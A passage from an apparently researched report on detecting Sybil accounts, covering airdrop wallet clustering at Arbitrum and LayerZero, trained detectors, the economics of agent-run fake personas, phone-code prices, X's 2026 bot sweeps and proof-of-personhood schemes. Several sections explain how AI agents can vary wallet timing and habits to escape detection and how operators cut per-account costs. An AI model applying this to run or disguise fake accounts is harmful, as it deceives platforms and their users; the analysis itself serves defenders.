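5. Look for known patterns, such as a common funder or similar activity.
6. Apply a cut-off. One of Arbitrum's patterns was a cluster of more than 20 wallets that transferred funds among themselves.

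Suppose Farid funds five wallets on the same day:

| Wallet | Received from Farid | First action | Sequence of actions | Last payment out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 ETH at 09:00 | 09:14 | Bridge, trade, lend | To Farid |
| 2 | 0.010 ETH at 09:02 | 09:15 | Bridge, trade, lend | To Farid |
| 3 | 0.010 ETH at 09:04 | 09:19 | Bridge, trade, lend | To Farid |
| 4 | 0.010 ETH at 09:06 | 09:20 | Bridge, trade, lend | To Farid |
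| 5 | 0.050 ETH at 18:30 | Nine days later | Buy a digital artwork | None |

The funding payments form a star with Farid's wallet at the centre. All six wallets belong to one group if an analyst ignores the direction of payments. If the analyst requires that money can travel from every wallet to every other, wallet 5 is excluded because it never paid anyone in the group. The wallets' activity also supports excluding it. Wallets 1 to 4 each started 13 to 15 minutes after they were funded and did the same three things in the same order, while wallet 5 could easily be a present to Farid's sister.

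Farid could also have funded the wallets in a chain, paying wallet 1, which paid wallet 2, and so on. No two wallets would then have the same funder, but step 3 would still find them because each is connected to the next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* that the star pattern costs an operator less in transaction fees.

A cut-off of 20 would let Farid's wallets through. It protects families and people who keep a few wallets for different purposes, but it also lets anyone farm with a small group of wallets. A lower cut-off would catch more farmers but wrongly flag more families, and the payment graph doesn't show where to set it. Liu and colleagues complain that analysts usually choose such thresholds from vague experience and can't check the results.

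### Arbitrum's airdrop in 2023

About 2.3 million wallets had moved money onto Arbitrum by February 2023, when the organisers of its token distribution took the snapshot they would use to decide eligibility. The analytics firm Nansen helped design the eligibility rules and describes the results in *An on chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community*. The rules made 625,143 wallets eligible. The organisers excluded about 135,000 as Sybils and another 37,000 because they belonged to exchanges, bridges and similar services.

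The points system did some of the screening too. A wallet lost a point if all its transactions fell within 48 hours, and another if it held almost no ether and had used only one smart contract. Wallets that an earlier bounty programme had identified as Sybils got nothing. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that more than a million wallets had made all their transactions within two days.

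Nansen acknowledges that a farmer's wallet and a genuine user's can look identical, and says that a person checked the clusters for mistakes. Neither Nansen nor the Arbitrum Foundation mentions an appeal for people wrongly flagged despite that check. They also seem to disagree about the penalty. Nansen writes that the Sybils were excluded, but the Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts* says that each cluster was collapsed into a single recipient. Someone with 30 wallets would receive nothing by Nansen's account and one grant by the Foundation's.

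*Advanced Analysis For Arbitrum Airdrop* (2023), by X-explore and WuBlockchain, reports that the organisers also missed many farmers. X-explore, another analytics firm, used its own model to identify 148,595 Sybil wallets that received 21.8% of the tokens handed out. If both lists were accurate, Arbitrum's screening caught just under half of the Sybils. But X-explore's list also comes from clustering, and no outsider confirmed it, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

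X-explore found a further sign that the size limit mattered. It grouped 279,328 of the recipients into more than 60,000 communities of wallets that frequently exchanged funds with each other, an average of fewer than five wallets per community. X-explore calls these "same-person" addresses, which overstates the evidence because couples and business partners also exchange funds frequently.

Other operators escaped detection because of what the organisers left out of the graph. One address funded 1,274 recipients through a smart contract that pays many wallets at once, and the organisers lost the link between those wallets when they left out the contract. Another 198 wallets sent their money to a common destination only after the February cut-off date. A third group of 202 had slightly different histories on Arbitrum but identical ones on another network, Optimism, which the organisers hadn't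 checked.

### Exchanges hide some links and create others

The largest gap involved exchanges, the companies where people buy and sell cryptocurrency. An exchange pays out its customers' withdrawals from a few shared addresses, so the ledger shows that the exchange paid a wallet, but not which customer requested the payment. If an analyst leaves these addresses in the graph, thousands of strangers have the same funder and end up in one false cluster. If the analyst removes them, an operator who withdraws separately to each wallet leaves no funding link between the wallets.

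Amounts and dates can sometimes restore the missing link between wallets. X-explore found 2,997 recipients that had each withdrawn between 0.00114 and 0.00116 ETH, about $2, from the exchange Binance over five days in August 2022. If customers had made 10,000 small withdrawals in those five days, in amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.01 ETH, only about 20 would have fallen in that range.

But real people don't choose all amounts equally often. X-explore also lists 645 recipients that withdrew 0.05 ETH over four days and 1,035 that withdrew 0.003 ETH over four days. Many strangers might pick such round numbers, especially if a popular guide recommends them. These groups are therefore much weaker evidence than the first, unless the wallets also acted alike afterwards.

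The exchange itself can usually tell whether the wallets share an owner, because it knows which customer made each withdrawal. Outsiders may get another chance to link them when the operator sells the tokens. Exchanges commonly give each customer a personal deposit address, so wallets that pay into the same one probably share an exchange account. *ZAPs* (2026), which proposes a scoring system for blockchain rewards, credits the researcher Victor with turning this reuse of deposit addresses into a clustering method. Nansen gives the example of about 400 very similar Arbitrum wallets that had all sent funds to a single deposit address.

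### LayerZero's bounty hunt in 2024

In May 2024, LayerZero, a service that carries messages between blockchains, asked farmers to report their own wallets. Almost six million wallets had used the service by then. *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024) set out the terms. Farmers who reported themselves within two weeks would keep 15% of their tokens, and those the company identified later would get nothing. After that, anyone could report further Sybils and earn 10% of the tokens those wallets would have received.

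LayerZero described Sybil activity much more broadly than one person posing as many. Its description included running tens or thousands of wallets, but also moving a worthless digital collectible between blockchains, using certain applications popular with farmers, and sending one cent back and forth. Someone with only one wallet could do any of the last three. The announcement added, "If you think you are a sybil, you are most likely a sybil," which gives no way to check a classification. Definitions also vary in research, and *From Slang to Standards*, by Li, Chen and Cai, lists this inconsistency among the basic problems of existing methods for detecting airdrop hunters.

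Owners had reported up to about 100,000 wallets by 13 May, according to the news site ForkLog. These confessions are unusually good data because they don't come from a clustering rule and each owner had to prove control of the wallet with a signature. But they aren't a fair sample of farmers, since people who expected to be caught had the most reason to confess. A nervous but honest user might also have confessed to secure the 15%.

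The company then published its own list of 803,093 suspected wallets. Qureshi reports in *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* that the company had started with more than two million and tightened its criteria to avoid false positives. The result depends heavily on judgement, since the stricter criteria removed about 1.2 million wallets whose behaviour had not changed.

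The rules in LayerZero's *sybil report* required a bounty hunter to name at least 20 wallets and explain a method that was easy to verify and unlikely to catch real users. But only the first person to report a wallet could collect the bounty, which encouraged speed over care.

People who thought they had been wrongly listed could fill in a form, according to Binance's *LayerZero CEO announces appeal process for misreported witch addresses* (2024) ("witch" is a translation of a Chinese term for Sybil). LayerZero received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours of opening the bounty programme, its chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, said in a statement quoted by ForkLog. Farmers can appeal too, so the number of appeals doesn't measure how many people were wrongly listed. But a project needs a lot of staff to examine each case properly at that volume.

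The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024) reports that 1.28 million wallets qualified. Most of the other 4.7 million were never on the suspect list, so it would be wrong to count them all as Sybils. Pellegrino said the campaign recovered nearly 10 million tokens, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Initiates ZRO Token Airdrop*. That is about 12% of the 85 million available to users at launch.

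Daily traffic on LayerZero fell from 348,000 messages, the day before the company took its snapshot of past use, to 31,000 on 17 June. This is good evidence that many users had come mainly for the airdrop, but it doesn't show how many people controlled the wallets. The same drop could come from ten thousand people with one wallet each or from one operator with ten thousand wallets.

Later projects have also tried to avoid punishing real users. For an airdrop by the network Linea, Nansen helped cut the list from 1,297,203 wallets to 780,243 and says it favoured precision over recall. Its method is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how well it succeeded.

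### Detectors that learn from earlier clusters

A project that has already labelled many Sybil wallets can train a model on them. Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked in Binance's risk department, trained one on 193,701 wallets from a Binance airdrop, 23,240 of them labelled as Sybils.

For each wallet, they traced payments two steps back and two steps forward. They summarised the result in 75 numbers, including the dates of the wallet's first funding, first transaction and first airdrop activity, the amounts it sent and received, and how many wallets it dealt with. They then trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. They compared it with a clustering method from the analytics company Trusta:

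| Method | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusta's clustering | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are excellent scores, and the rarity of Sybils is less of a problem here than on a social network. In this dataset, 12% of wallets were Sybils, and Liu and colleagues say that some airdrops have had more than 30%. With the same error rates, the model's precision would be about 98% if 30% of wallets were Sybils and about 71% if 2% were.

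The labels are a much bigger worry. Binance identified suspects through manual analysis and clustering, took back their rewards and let them appeal. Liu and colleagues counted a wallet as a Sybil if its owner didn't appeal or lost the appeal. The model therefore learned largely to reproduce Binance's earlier judgements, including its mistakes. Trusta's lower scores may partly reflect differences between its rules and Binance's rather than worse detection.

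The appeals add some independent evidence, since they gave honest owners a way to clear themselves. But some owners probably didn't appeal, particularly if the reward was small. Liu and colleagues also removed wallets used for more than a year, 2.6% of the data, so the scores don't cover operators who maintain old wallets.

A fairer test would use labels from outside the payment graph, such as the confessions LayerZero collected from wallet owners. *ZAPs* groups wallets by their first funder and then scores how uniformly each group behaves. Testing such a system on wallets whose owners had confessed would show whether the wallets in each group share an owner or only a funder.

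### When agents hold the wallets

AI agents weaken the behavioural evidence. Farid's four wallets were easy to group because a script made them do the same things at the same speed. An agent could give each wallet its own habits and spread its activity over months. In Liu and colleagues' model, the dates of a wallet's first funding, first transaction and first airdrop activity were among the ten most informative features. Their data ends in May 2024, so we can infer little from the model's scores about how well it would detect agents that vary those dates.

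Even if an AI agent makes a wallet's activity look natural, the wallet still has to get funds from somewhere, and the operator still has to sell the tokens to make a profit. Both transactions are public. However, the sale usually comes after the airdrop, too late to withhold the tokens. A project that hands out tokens in stages, as LayerZero planned to do over three years, could use evidence from the first stage to exclude wallets from the next.

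The first ether a wallet receives to cover its fees is becoming a less reliable clue to its owner. In a common form of x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services, the paying wallet only signs an authorisation, and an intermediary submits the transaction and pays the fee. A wallet that makes only such payments may never need ether, so it may have no first ether payment to trace, and an analyst would have to follow the dollar-backed tokens it spends.

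Many AI agents already have wallets, at least by number of registrations. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registered agent identities on 26 blockchains in August 2026. They also found 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days on Base, a low-cost network connected to Ethereum, totalling $639,049 and averaging about five cents each. Of 605 sampled wallets linked to agents, 445 had sent at least one transaction that year. Companies are also making it easier for ordinary customers to use such agents, as Riley (2026) reports in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*.

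A registration doesn't show that an agent is operating. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the same registry, ERC-8004, on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) likewise found that most of the AI investment agents it surveyed don't trade on their own.

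The registry also lets clients rate agents, and Sybils are already a serious problem there. An agent's owner can't rate it from the wallet that controls it, but can use another wallet because the rule applies only to addresses. A rating costs about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated Sybils, depending on the blockchain. When they excluded those reviewers' ratings on Base, 87% of the rated agents there had no valid feedback left.

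Agents also create new false links between wallets. On Ethereum, 1% of owners held 58.5% of the registered agents, which Xiong and colleagues attribute partly to platforms that register agents and distribute them to others. If such a platform also pays the first fees for all its customers, it becomes the centre of a star in the transaction graph, connected to thousands of unrelated owners. Analysts would have to remove it as they do an exchange, which would again hide the links between the wallets of any operator who used the platform.

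### Farcaster's two graphs

Farcaster, a social network similar to X, lets users publicly attach wallets to their accounts, so researchers can study follows and payments together. In *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 159.5 million follows and 87.7 million payment records. They found that 574,829 accounts, or 64%, had at least one wallet attached.

The payment graph and the social graph could each catch accounts that the other misses. Suppose an operator runs 300 agent accounts that have befriended real people, so trust ranking places them among honest users. If one private wallet funded 250 of them, those accounts form a star around it in the payment graph. If the operator funded them through an exchange instead, the star disappears, but any accounts that mostly follow one another still stand out in the social graph.

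Payments on Farcaster can be misleading, however. The network pays weekly rewards to qualifying users, so many strangers have a payer in common. Yang and colleagues also found that tips between different communities were 1.3 to 2 times as common among pairs who didn't follow each other, so a payment often reaches someone outside the sender's circle. Someone who persuades a friend to join may also send them money and follow them, and their accounts then look linked in both the payment graph and the follow graph even though they belong to different people.

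*Farcaster sybil account detection using graph-based and machine learning models* (Neiverth, 2025) tests a detector that combines SybilSCAR, which spreads known labels through the social graph, with models trained on profiles, timing and connections. The detector doesn't use funding links. SybilSCAR alone had an AUC of 0.95 and the trained models 0.98. Averaging their outputs gave 0.99.

The labels make these scores hard to trust. Neiverth took about 4,000 Sybils from Bot or Not, an application that uses a language model to judge whether an account is automated. A manual check of 50 suggested that 90% were Sybils, but it relied on signs such as spam and AI-written text, which don't show whether accounts share an owner. Bot or Not's human labels were also unreliable, since Neiverth judged that 75% of a sample of accounts with that label were Sybils.

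Neiverth therefore identified 416 honest accounts by hand. He found 376 of them among accounts followed by people who were already verified, so the honest accounts were unusually well connected to one another, which is the pattern SybilSCAR is designed to detect. Only 116 of the 416 were left for the test. Neiverth had also judged about 45% of a random sample of active accounts too ambiguous to label, and a test that leaves out such accounts is much easier than real use. SybilSCAR could score only about 300,000 of the 800,000 accounts, because the rest had no mutual follows.

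Farcaster offers better labels for wallet clustering because many users have publicly linked several wallets to one account. A researcher could hide those links, run a clustering method on the payments alone, and count how many of the linked pairs it finds. People who declare their wallets have no reason to disguise the connection, so the result would be an optimistic estimate of how well the method finds operators who hide it. The test would still be more informative than one whose labels came from clustering.

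## What an agent-run account costs, and identity checks that raise the cost

An agent-run account costs its operator money even if no detector ever finds it. The operator pays for a phone number, a network connection and the model behind the agent, and has to replace any account the platform bans. An operator who wants a profit will stop once accounts cost more than they earn, so a platform can protect itself without finding every fake.

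### The operator's budget

| Item | When the operator pays | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Once per account | Little |
| Phone or identity verification | Once, or at every check | Little |
| Network address | Every month | Nothing |
| Reading and writing | Every month | Model use replaces wages |
| Waiting until the account looks established | Once | The wait is just as long, but cheaper to fill |
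| Attack edges | Once per friendship | Model use replaces wages |
| Replacement after bans | At every ban | Each replacement is cheaper |

Researchers who run AI personas have the same costs. For *Victim as a Service* (2025), a team built personas to keep scammers talking and had to get each one its own network address, email address and phone verification.

The cost of keeping one useful account for a month is

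C = M + b × S ÷ (1 − b)ʷ

M is the monthly running cost, which covers the network address and the reading and writing. S is the cost of starting one account, including its running costs before it becomes useful. The platform bans a share *b* of accounts each month, and a new account becomes useful after *w* months. If *b* is 20% and *w* is one month, the operator has to replace one in five useful accounts every month. Only 80% of new accounts survive the wait, so the operator has to start 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 new accounts a month for each useful one.

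### The price of a phone number

Most platforms send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone number, and many companies sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification code cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025. SIM cards are expensive in those countries, and buyers have to show photo ID. The average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Codes averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.10 for X, so the codes for 1,000 X accounts would cost about $100.

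When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The first supplier is therefore cheaper per working code only if it charges less than about 23% of the second one's price. The team attributes much of the difference in reliability to virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. Bought accounts can be just as unreliable. If only a tenth of IntelEye's purchased accounts worked, as its co-founder said, each working account cost ten times its list price.

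The Cambridge team proposes that governments regulate SIM cards to raise account prices. Japan's prices suggest this can work, but an operator can register a Facebook account in a country where accounts are cheap and use it to post about another country's politics. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, which reveals its country, so operators need local numbers. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the team found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Strict SIM rules in one country would therefore protect its messaging apps better than its social networks.

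### An agent, a reviewer and a paid writer

Suppose a persona on X writes 100 posts a month. Its phone verification code costs $0.10, or $0.11 if one in ten codes fails. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) uses 2013–14 prices for an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which add up to about half a cent.

The remaining figures are assumptions. The network address costs $2 a month. Model prices differ widely, so the example uses 3 cents per post or message, which includes the cost of what the agent reads before writing it. The account spends its first month posting and making ten friends. Each friendship takes 20 messages, including messages to people who decline.

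*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) gives a simple way to compare the costs of using an AI model and paid staff. A human-written post costs the hourly wage divided by the number of posts a person writes in an hour. A model-written post that a person reviews costs the model's price per post plus the hourly wage divided by the number of posts reviewed in an hour. At a wage of $5 an hour, a human-written post costs 50 cents if a person writes ten an hour, and a model-written post costs about 11 cents if a person reviews 60 an hour.

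| | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer | Paid writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post or message | $0.03 | $0.11 | $0.50 |
| Monthly running cost (M) | $5.00 | $13.33 | $52.00 |
| Ten friendships | $6.00 | $22.67 | $100.00 |
| Start-up cost (S) | $11.12 | $36.12 | $152.12 |
| Monthly cost if 5% are banned | $5.59 | $15.23 | $60.01 |
| Monthly cost if 20% are banned | $7.78 | $22.36 | $90.03 |
| Monthly cost if 50% are banned | $16.12 | $49.45 | $204.12 |
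| Monthly cost if 80% are banned | $49.47 | $157.80 | $660.47 |

On these assumptions, an agent costs less than a tenth as much as a paid writer. Even if the model cost 30 cents per post instead of 3, the agent's account would cost about $55 a month at a 20% ban rate, well below $90.

Reviewers are expensive too. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) predicts that most campaigns will keep a person checking the model's output, and finds that wages would then make up most of the cost of content. In the example, dropping the reviewer cuts the monthly cost by about two thirds at a 20% ban rate. The operators of the Iranian campaign left the posting to agents, so they may have saved most of this money.

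At a 20% ban rate, registration and phone verification account for only 3 cents of the agent's $7.78 cost. Even at the Japanese price, the phone code would add only $1.34 a month. Bans raise the cost much more, but a platform would have to ban about 83% of agent accounts every month to make them as expensive as human-run accounts with a 5% ban rate.

Waiting periods make bans more effective. If new accounts were useless for three months instead of one, the agent's monthly cost would rise from $7.78 to about $12 at a 20% ban rate, and from $16 to about $64 at 50%. (The formula gives higher figures for long waits because it also includes the operator's costs for the months after a ban.) But honest newcomers have to wait too. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites an analysis by Friedman and Resnick showing that communities where pseudonyms are easy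 to get have to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. Operators can skip the wait by buying old accounts. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) lists age and verified identity among the marks of a sophisticated account.

### When one purchase serves many accounts

The costs in the table include a separate phone number and network address for each account, but operators can share these across accounts. Maleki and colleagues call the saving identity amortization. If a shared resource costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account has its own costs *c*, each account costs *K/m + c* instead of *K + c*.

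They worked this out for Google accounts at 2013–14 prices. A code for one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents, and they assumed that one card could verify five accounts, because 58% of the abusive accounts in an earlier study were registered with phone numbers that had at least five accounts. The card therefore cost up to 8.4 cents per account. With the half-cent for email and CAPTCHA included, an estimate that charges each account for its own code is 1.6 times the cost of using a shared 42-cent card, and 4.3 times the cost if the card is 14 cents.

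Raising the price of verification may therefore hurt honest users more than operators. In this example, if a code costs one cent more, an honest user pays the extra cent and an operator with SIM cards pays nothing extra. A limit of three accounts per number works better. The 42-cent card then costs 14 cents per account, the same as a code, so using one card for several accounts saves nothing over buying codes, and someone who needs only one account pays no more than before. However, the limit affects families that share one phone. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* describes a similar limit on how many times people can use one device for verification, and suggests that anyone who reaches it borrow a friend's or relative's device.

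Loosening a limit can make an attack cheaper. In 2023 Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, raised the number of relays it accepts per address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculated that an attacker who wanted a quarter of the relays in one role would then have needed 118 addresses instead of 469. This cut the cost of the attack by 8% to 72%, depending on how expensive an address is compared with a relay.

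Sharing also leaves evidence that can link the accounts. If five of the personas in the example shared a $2 network address, each would save $1.60 a month. But if that link helped the platform find them and raised the ban rate from 20% to more than about 32%, sharing would cost the operator more than it saved.

Staff are also a shared cost, because somebody has to build and maintain the agents. If that work costs $4,000 a month, it adds $4 a month per account in a network of 1,000 accounts, but $80 in a network of 50. Agents are therefore cheaper per account for large operators, unless a small one can buy ready-made software.

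### What a friendship has to cost

The protection random-walk ranking gives depends on how much an operator must spend to befriend a real user. SybilRank guarantees a limit on the number of highly ranked Sybils per attack edge (a friendship between a Sybil and a real account), so it deters an operator only while an edge costs more than the Sybils it admits are worth.

With a million accounts, and taking the unknown constant in the bound as 1, each attack edge could let in about 20 highly ranked Sybils. In the example, each friendship costs $10 with a paid writer, so the Sybils must earn an average of 50 cents each, after other costs, to cover it. With an agent it costs 60 cents, so they need only 3 cents each. The bound still holds, but it would deter far fewer operators. If people were so cautious that each friendship took 200 messages instead of 20, the agent's cost would rise to $6.

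Criminals have a strong reason to automate romance scams, in which staff spend weeks winning a victim's trust before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on 34 interviews with insiders from late 2024 and 2025, all of whom mentioned using AI in their daily operations. The syndicates also employed software teams to explore further automation. The study concludes that the syndicates have the motive and the ability to automate the whole process, because most of the work is scripted text. This is good evidence of where the costs lie, but people still ran these operations at the time.

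### X's campaign against bots in 2026

X tried several ways of raising bot operators' costs in 2026. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), on 23 February it stopped developers from posting replies through its API unless the original author had mentioned or quoted their account. This removed a cheap way to automate replies, but operators could still have an agent use the website through a browser.

In July X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects posts about the sweep by Nikita Bier, X's head of product. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, about once every four and a half days. Bier said that X now responded within 12 to 18 hours, whereas Twitter had left such problems unsolved for months. A quick response gives a new method less time to earn back its cost, but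 it can also affect real people. One user whom X had wrongly labelled as spam got the account back about 12 hours after asking for a review.

In August X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). In October, before the US midterm elections, it suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). These counts don't give the ban rate in the formula, because nobody knows how many such accounts X missed.

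X also reduced what an account can earn. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that X began using its AI system, Grok, to find accounts that beg for likes and replies and to remove them from its revenue-sharing programme. Bier said that 99.99% of spam on X was economically motivated. He gave no data, but if he is roughly right, cutting the revenue should discourage most spammers. It will not stop a government that pays for accounts to influence an election.

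### Proving that somebody is there

On 8 October X added liveness checks. According to Hutchinson, X asks accounts whose activity looks automated to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks. X also plans to let people pass by waving a hand at the camera. The check is compulsory for flagged accounts, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'* (2026).

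*Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines liveness detection as deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically at the sensor. A selfie video sends X a recording of the user's face. With Face ID, the phone compares the user's face with the one stored on it and sends the app only the result.

Neither result shows that the person has only one account. Suppose an employee needs one minute to pass a check. At $5 an hour, that costs about 8 cents, less than the average price of a phone code for X. Passing one check for each of 1,000 accounts would take about 17 hours and cost $83. X could prevent this by limiting checks per phone, as Google does, or by comparing the faces in selfie videos, which would require keeping a large database of faces.

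Liveness checks don't necessarily stop account thieves either. Someone who steals an account also gets its age, friends and past verification, and can use their own face to prove a person is present. To catch them, X would need to know what the real owner looks like. Software can also fake a face. The insiders in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* described face-swapping in short "verification" video calls as routine. Those calls fooled people, so they are weaker evidence that face-swapping would fool software designed to detect it.

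After passing an identity check, the account's owner can hand it back to an agent. *What proof of human presence must mean* (Gervais, 2026) therefore argues that biometric checks should link a person's deliberate approval to specific actions. This makes sense for a bank transfer, but on a social network, confirming 100 posts a month at ten seconds each would take about 17 minutes. An operator could pay an employee $1.39 per account to do this, while millions of ordinary users would find it very annoying.

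### One credential per person

Proof of personhood aims to make each account require a different person, rather than just a phone number or a minute of somebody's time. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form of the idea, in which a trusted issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential.

World, formerly Worldcoin, has the best-known biometric version. Its Orb device scans a person's irises, and World compares the scan with earlier ones to check that the person hasn't already enrolled. A website later receives a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms that the user holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else about them. It also receives a number that stays the same each time that person visits but differs on every other site. The site can use this number to refuse a second account, but two sites can't use their numbers to match users.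 World says it has verified about 18 million people (cited in Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*).

Such a system is much harder for an operator to get around than a liveness check, because running 1,000 personas requires 1,000 people's credentials. But people can rent theirs out, as happened on Idena, a blockchain that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time. The simultaneous test made it hard for one person to pass as two, but Porcelli notes that "puppeteers" rented the verified users' keys. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that the guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share a credential and automated agents can't produce one. If one in 1,000 of World's users rented out a credential, operators would have 18,000 to choose from.

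In the earlier example with a 20% ban rate, renting each credential for a one-time payment of $20 raises an agent's monthly cost from $7.78 to $12.78. If the site keeps asking for fresh proof and the operator has to pay $20 every month, the cost rises to $32.78. Requiring repeated proof is therefore far more effective, unless the person renting out the credential has handed over the key permanently.

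The rent for a credential also depends on what its owner risks. If a site bans the credential and the owner can't get another, the owner permanently loses access to the site. Friedman and Resnick suggested a similar arrangement, with free but irreplaceable pseudonyms, as a way to avoid distrusting every newcomer. But mistaken bans become permanent too, so any site that adopts this needs a very good appeals process.

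Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that every EU country must offer by December 2026. A person would show the wallet to one registered issuer, which would sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them. The person's browser would then use one token to open a session on a site. The site could verify only that a trusted issuer had signed the token, and the issuer couldn't recognise it later, even with the site's help.

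If each person gets *k* tokens per period, those tokens can open at most *k* sessions on a site in that time, whether the person uses them, lends them to an agent or sells them. Under this construction, a rented token is indistinguishable from one that a person has given to their own agent. The limit isn't enforceable yet, because current wallets let people delete and replace the pseudonym that the issuer uses to count their tokens.

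Accepting more issuers weakens the limit too. If a site accepts three issuers, each with a limit of one per person, a person can appear three times. A platform that wants to include people who refuse iris scans or have no EU wallet has to accept this weaker limit.

Some people cooperate without selling anything. *IO Factory* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which human accounts post AI content that a central organiser has shaped. Each participant could be a real person with one account and a valid credential, so an identity check can't show who chose the words.

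Sites where agents take part openly face a different problem, because agents have no body to scan and copying one costs almost nothing (*Toward Web 4.0*, 2026). The paper suggests counting agents by their operators' attestations or by money they deposit, but no current standard guarantees that two agents have different operators.

### Vouching for strangers

BrightID asks users to confirm people they know and does not scan anyone's body. As *Proof-of-Social-Capital* (2025) describes it, software analyses the resulting graph to separate real users from groups of Sybils, so no company has to learn who the users are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) groups Proof of Humanity with BrightID. Proof of Humanity requires a photo, a video statement and an existing member to vouch for the applicant, and then lets anyone challenge the entry.

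BrightID shows an app that an account has a plausible place among people who have vouched for one another. Like any other graph method, it therefore depends on attack edges being expensive. Using agents saves the operator very little if members vouch only for people they have met in person, but if they vouch for friends they know only online, the operator can get a credential cheaply through friendships like the 60-cent one in the example. Someone with real friends can also earn the credential honestly and then hand the account to an agent.

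Proof of Humanity's public videos make copying easier to notice, but members give up their anonymity. The system also relies on people continuing to look for duplicates. Somebody may notice the same face twice in a registry of 500 people, but duplicates are much more likely to go undetected in a registry of five million.

Holding the check in person avoids some of these problems. Isenmann explains that the cryptocurrencies PopCoin and Encointer give each user an identifier at a physical gathering. If all the gatherings take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This meets Douceur's requirement that all identities take the test simultaneously, and uses a person's physical presence as the limited resource. An AI agent can't attend, but an operator can still pay people who did. In-person checks also exclude anyone who is ill, works at that hour or lives far away.

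### Exclusion and anonymity

Biometric checks also exclude some people. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) includes examples such as acid attack survivors and people healing from surgery, whose faces a camera may not accept at all. In one survey, 58% of people with facial differences who had tried passport e-gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. One liveness product wrongly rejected 0.14% of attempts in a laboratory, but its certificate gives no separate figure for people with facial differences.

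Companies can offer alternatives, and in 2025 India's Supreme Court ordered that they be available for checks that require blinking. But operators can use the easiest alternative too. If anyone who fails a face scan can receive a text message instead, a fake account costs ten cents again. An in-person appointment is better because an operator has to make a trip for every account, while an honest user makes only one. Che notes that Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, offers such appointments.

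Privacy critics have a strong case against linking accounts to identity documents. Malwarebytes' *X wants your biometric data* quotes X as saying that government ID and a selfie would help it "tie, for those that choose, an account to a real person". Someone who criticises their government under a false name could be in danger if the record of that link leaked or a court demanded it. The risk is greater when a few companies do most of the checks. Porcelli cites research on US states that require age checks, where one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that verify users. That provider often asks for a face photo, an ID and the name of the site the person is visiting.

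Defenders reply that a well-designed credential reveals less than today's methods do. A platform that can't ask for proof that a user is a person has to study typing, cursor movements and network addresses, which reveal a lot about everyone. Porcelli's tokens would give a site only one fact. This is a good argument for anonymous credentials, but not for selfie videos or passport scans.

Users of anonymous credentials still have to trust whoever enrols them. World's users have to let a private operator scan their irises. In Porcelli's system, a government that ran the issuer or obtained its records could see who had collected tokens, though not which sites they visited. It could also stop someone from getting more tokens by revoking their identity data. Needing the government's permission to post may be worse for a dissident than sharing a website with bots.

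### Deciding whom to check

A platform can limit these harms by checking only suspicious accounts. In the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, the detector flagged 18,000 agents and 49,000 people. Suppose the platform challenges all 67,000 accounts instead of suspending them, that 3% of the people fail, and that operators get 40% of the agents through. Then 10,800 agents and 1,470 people would fail the check, and 7,200 agents would pass it.

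| | Agents stopped | People wrongly stopped | People asked to take a check | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
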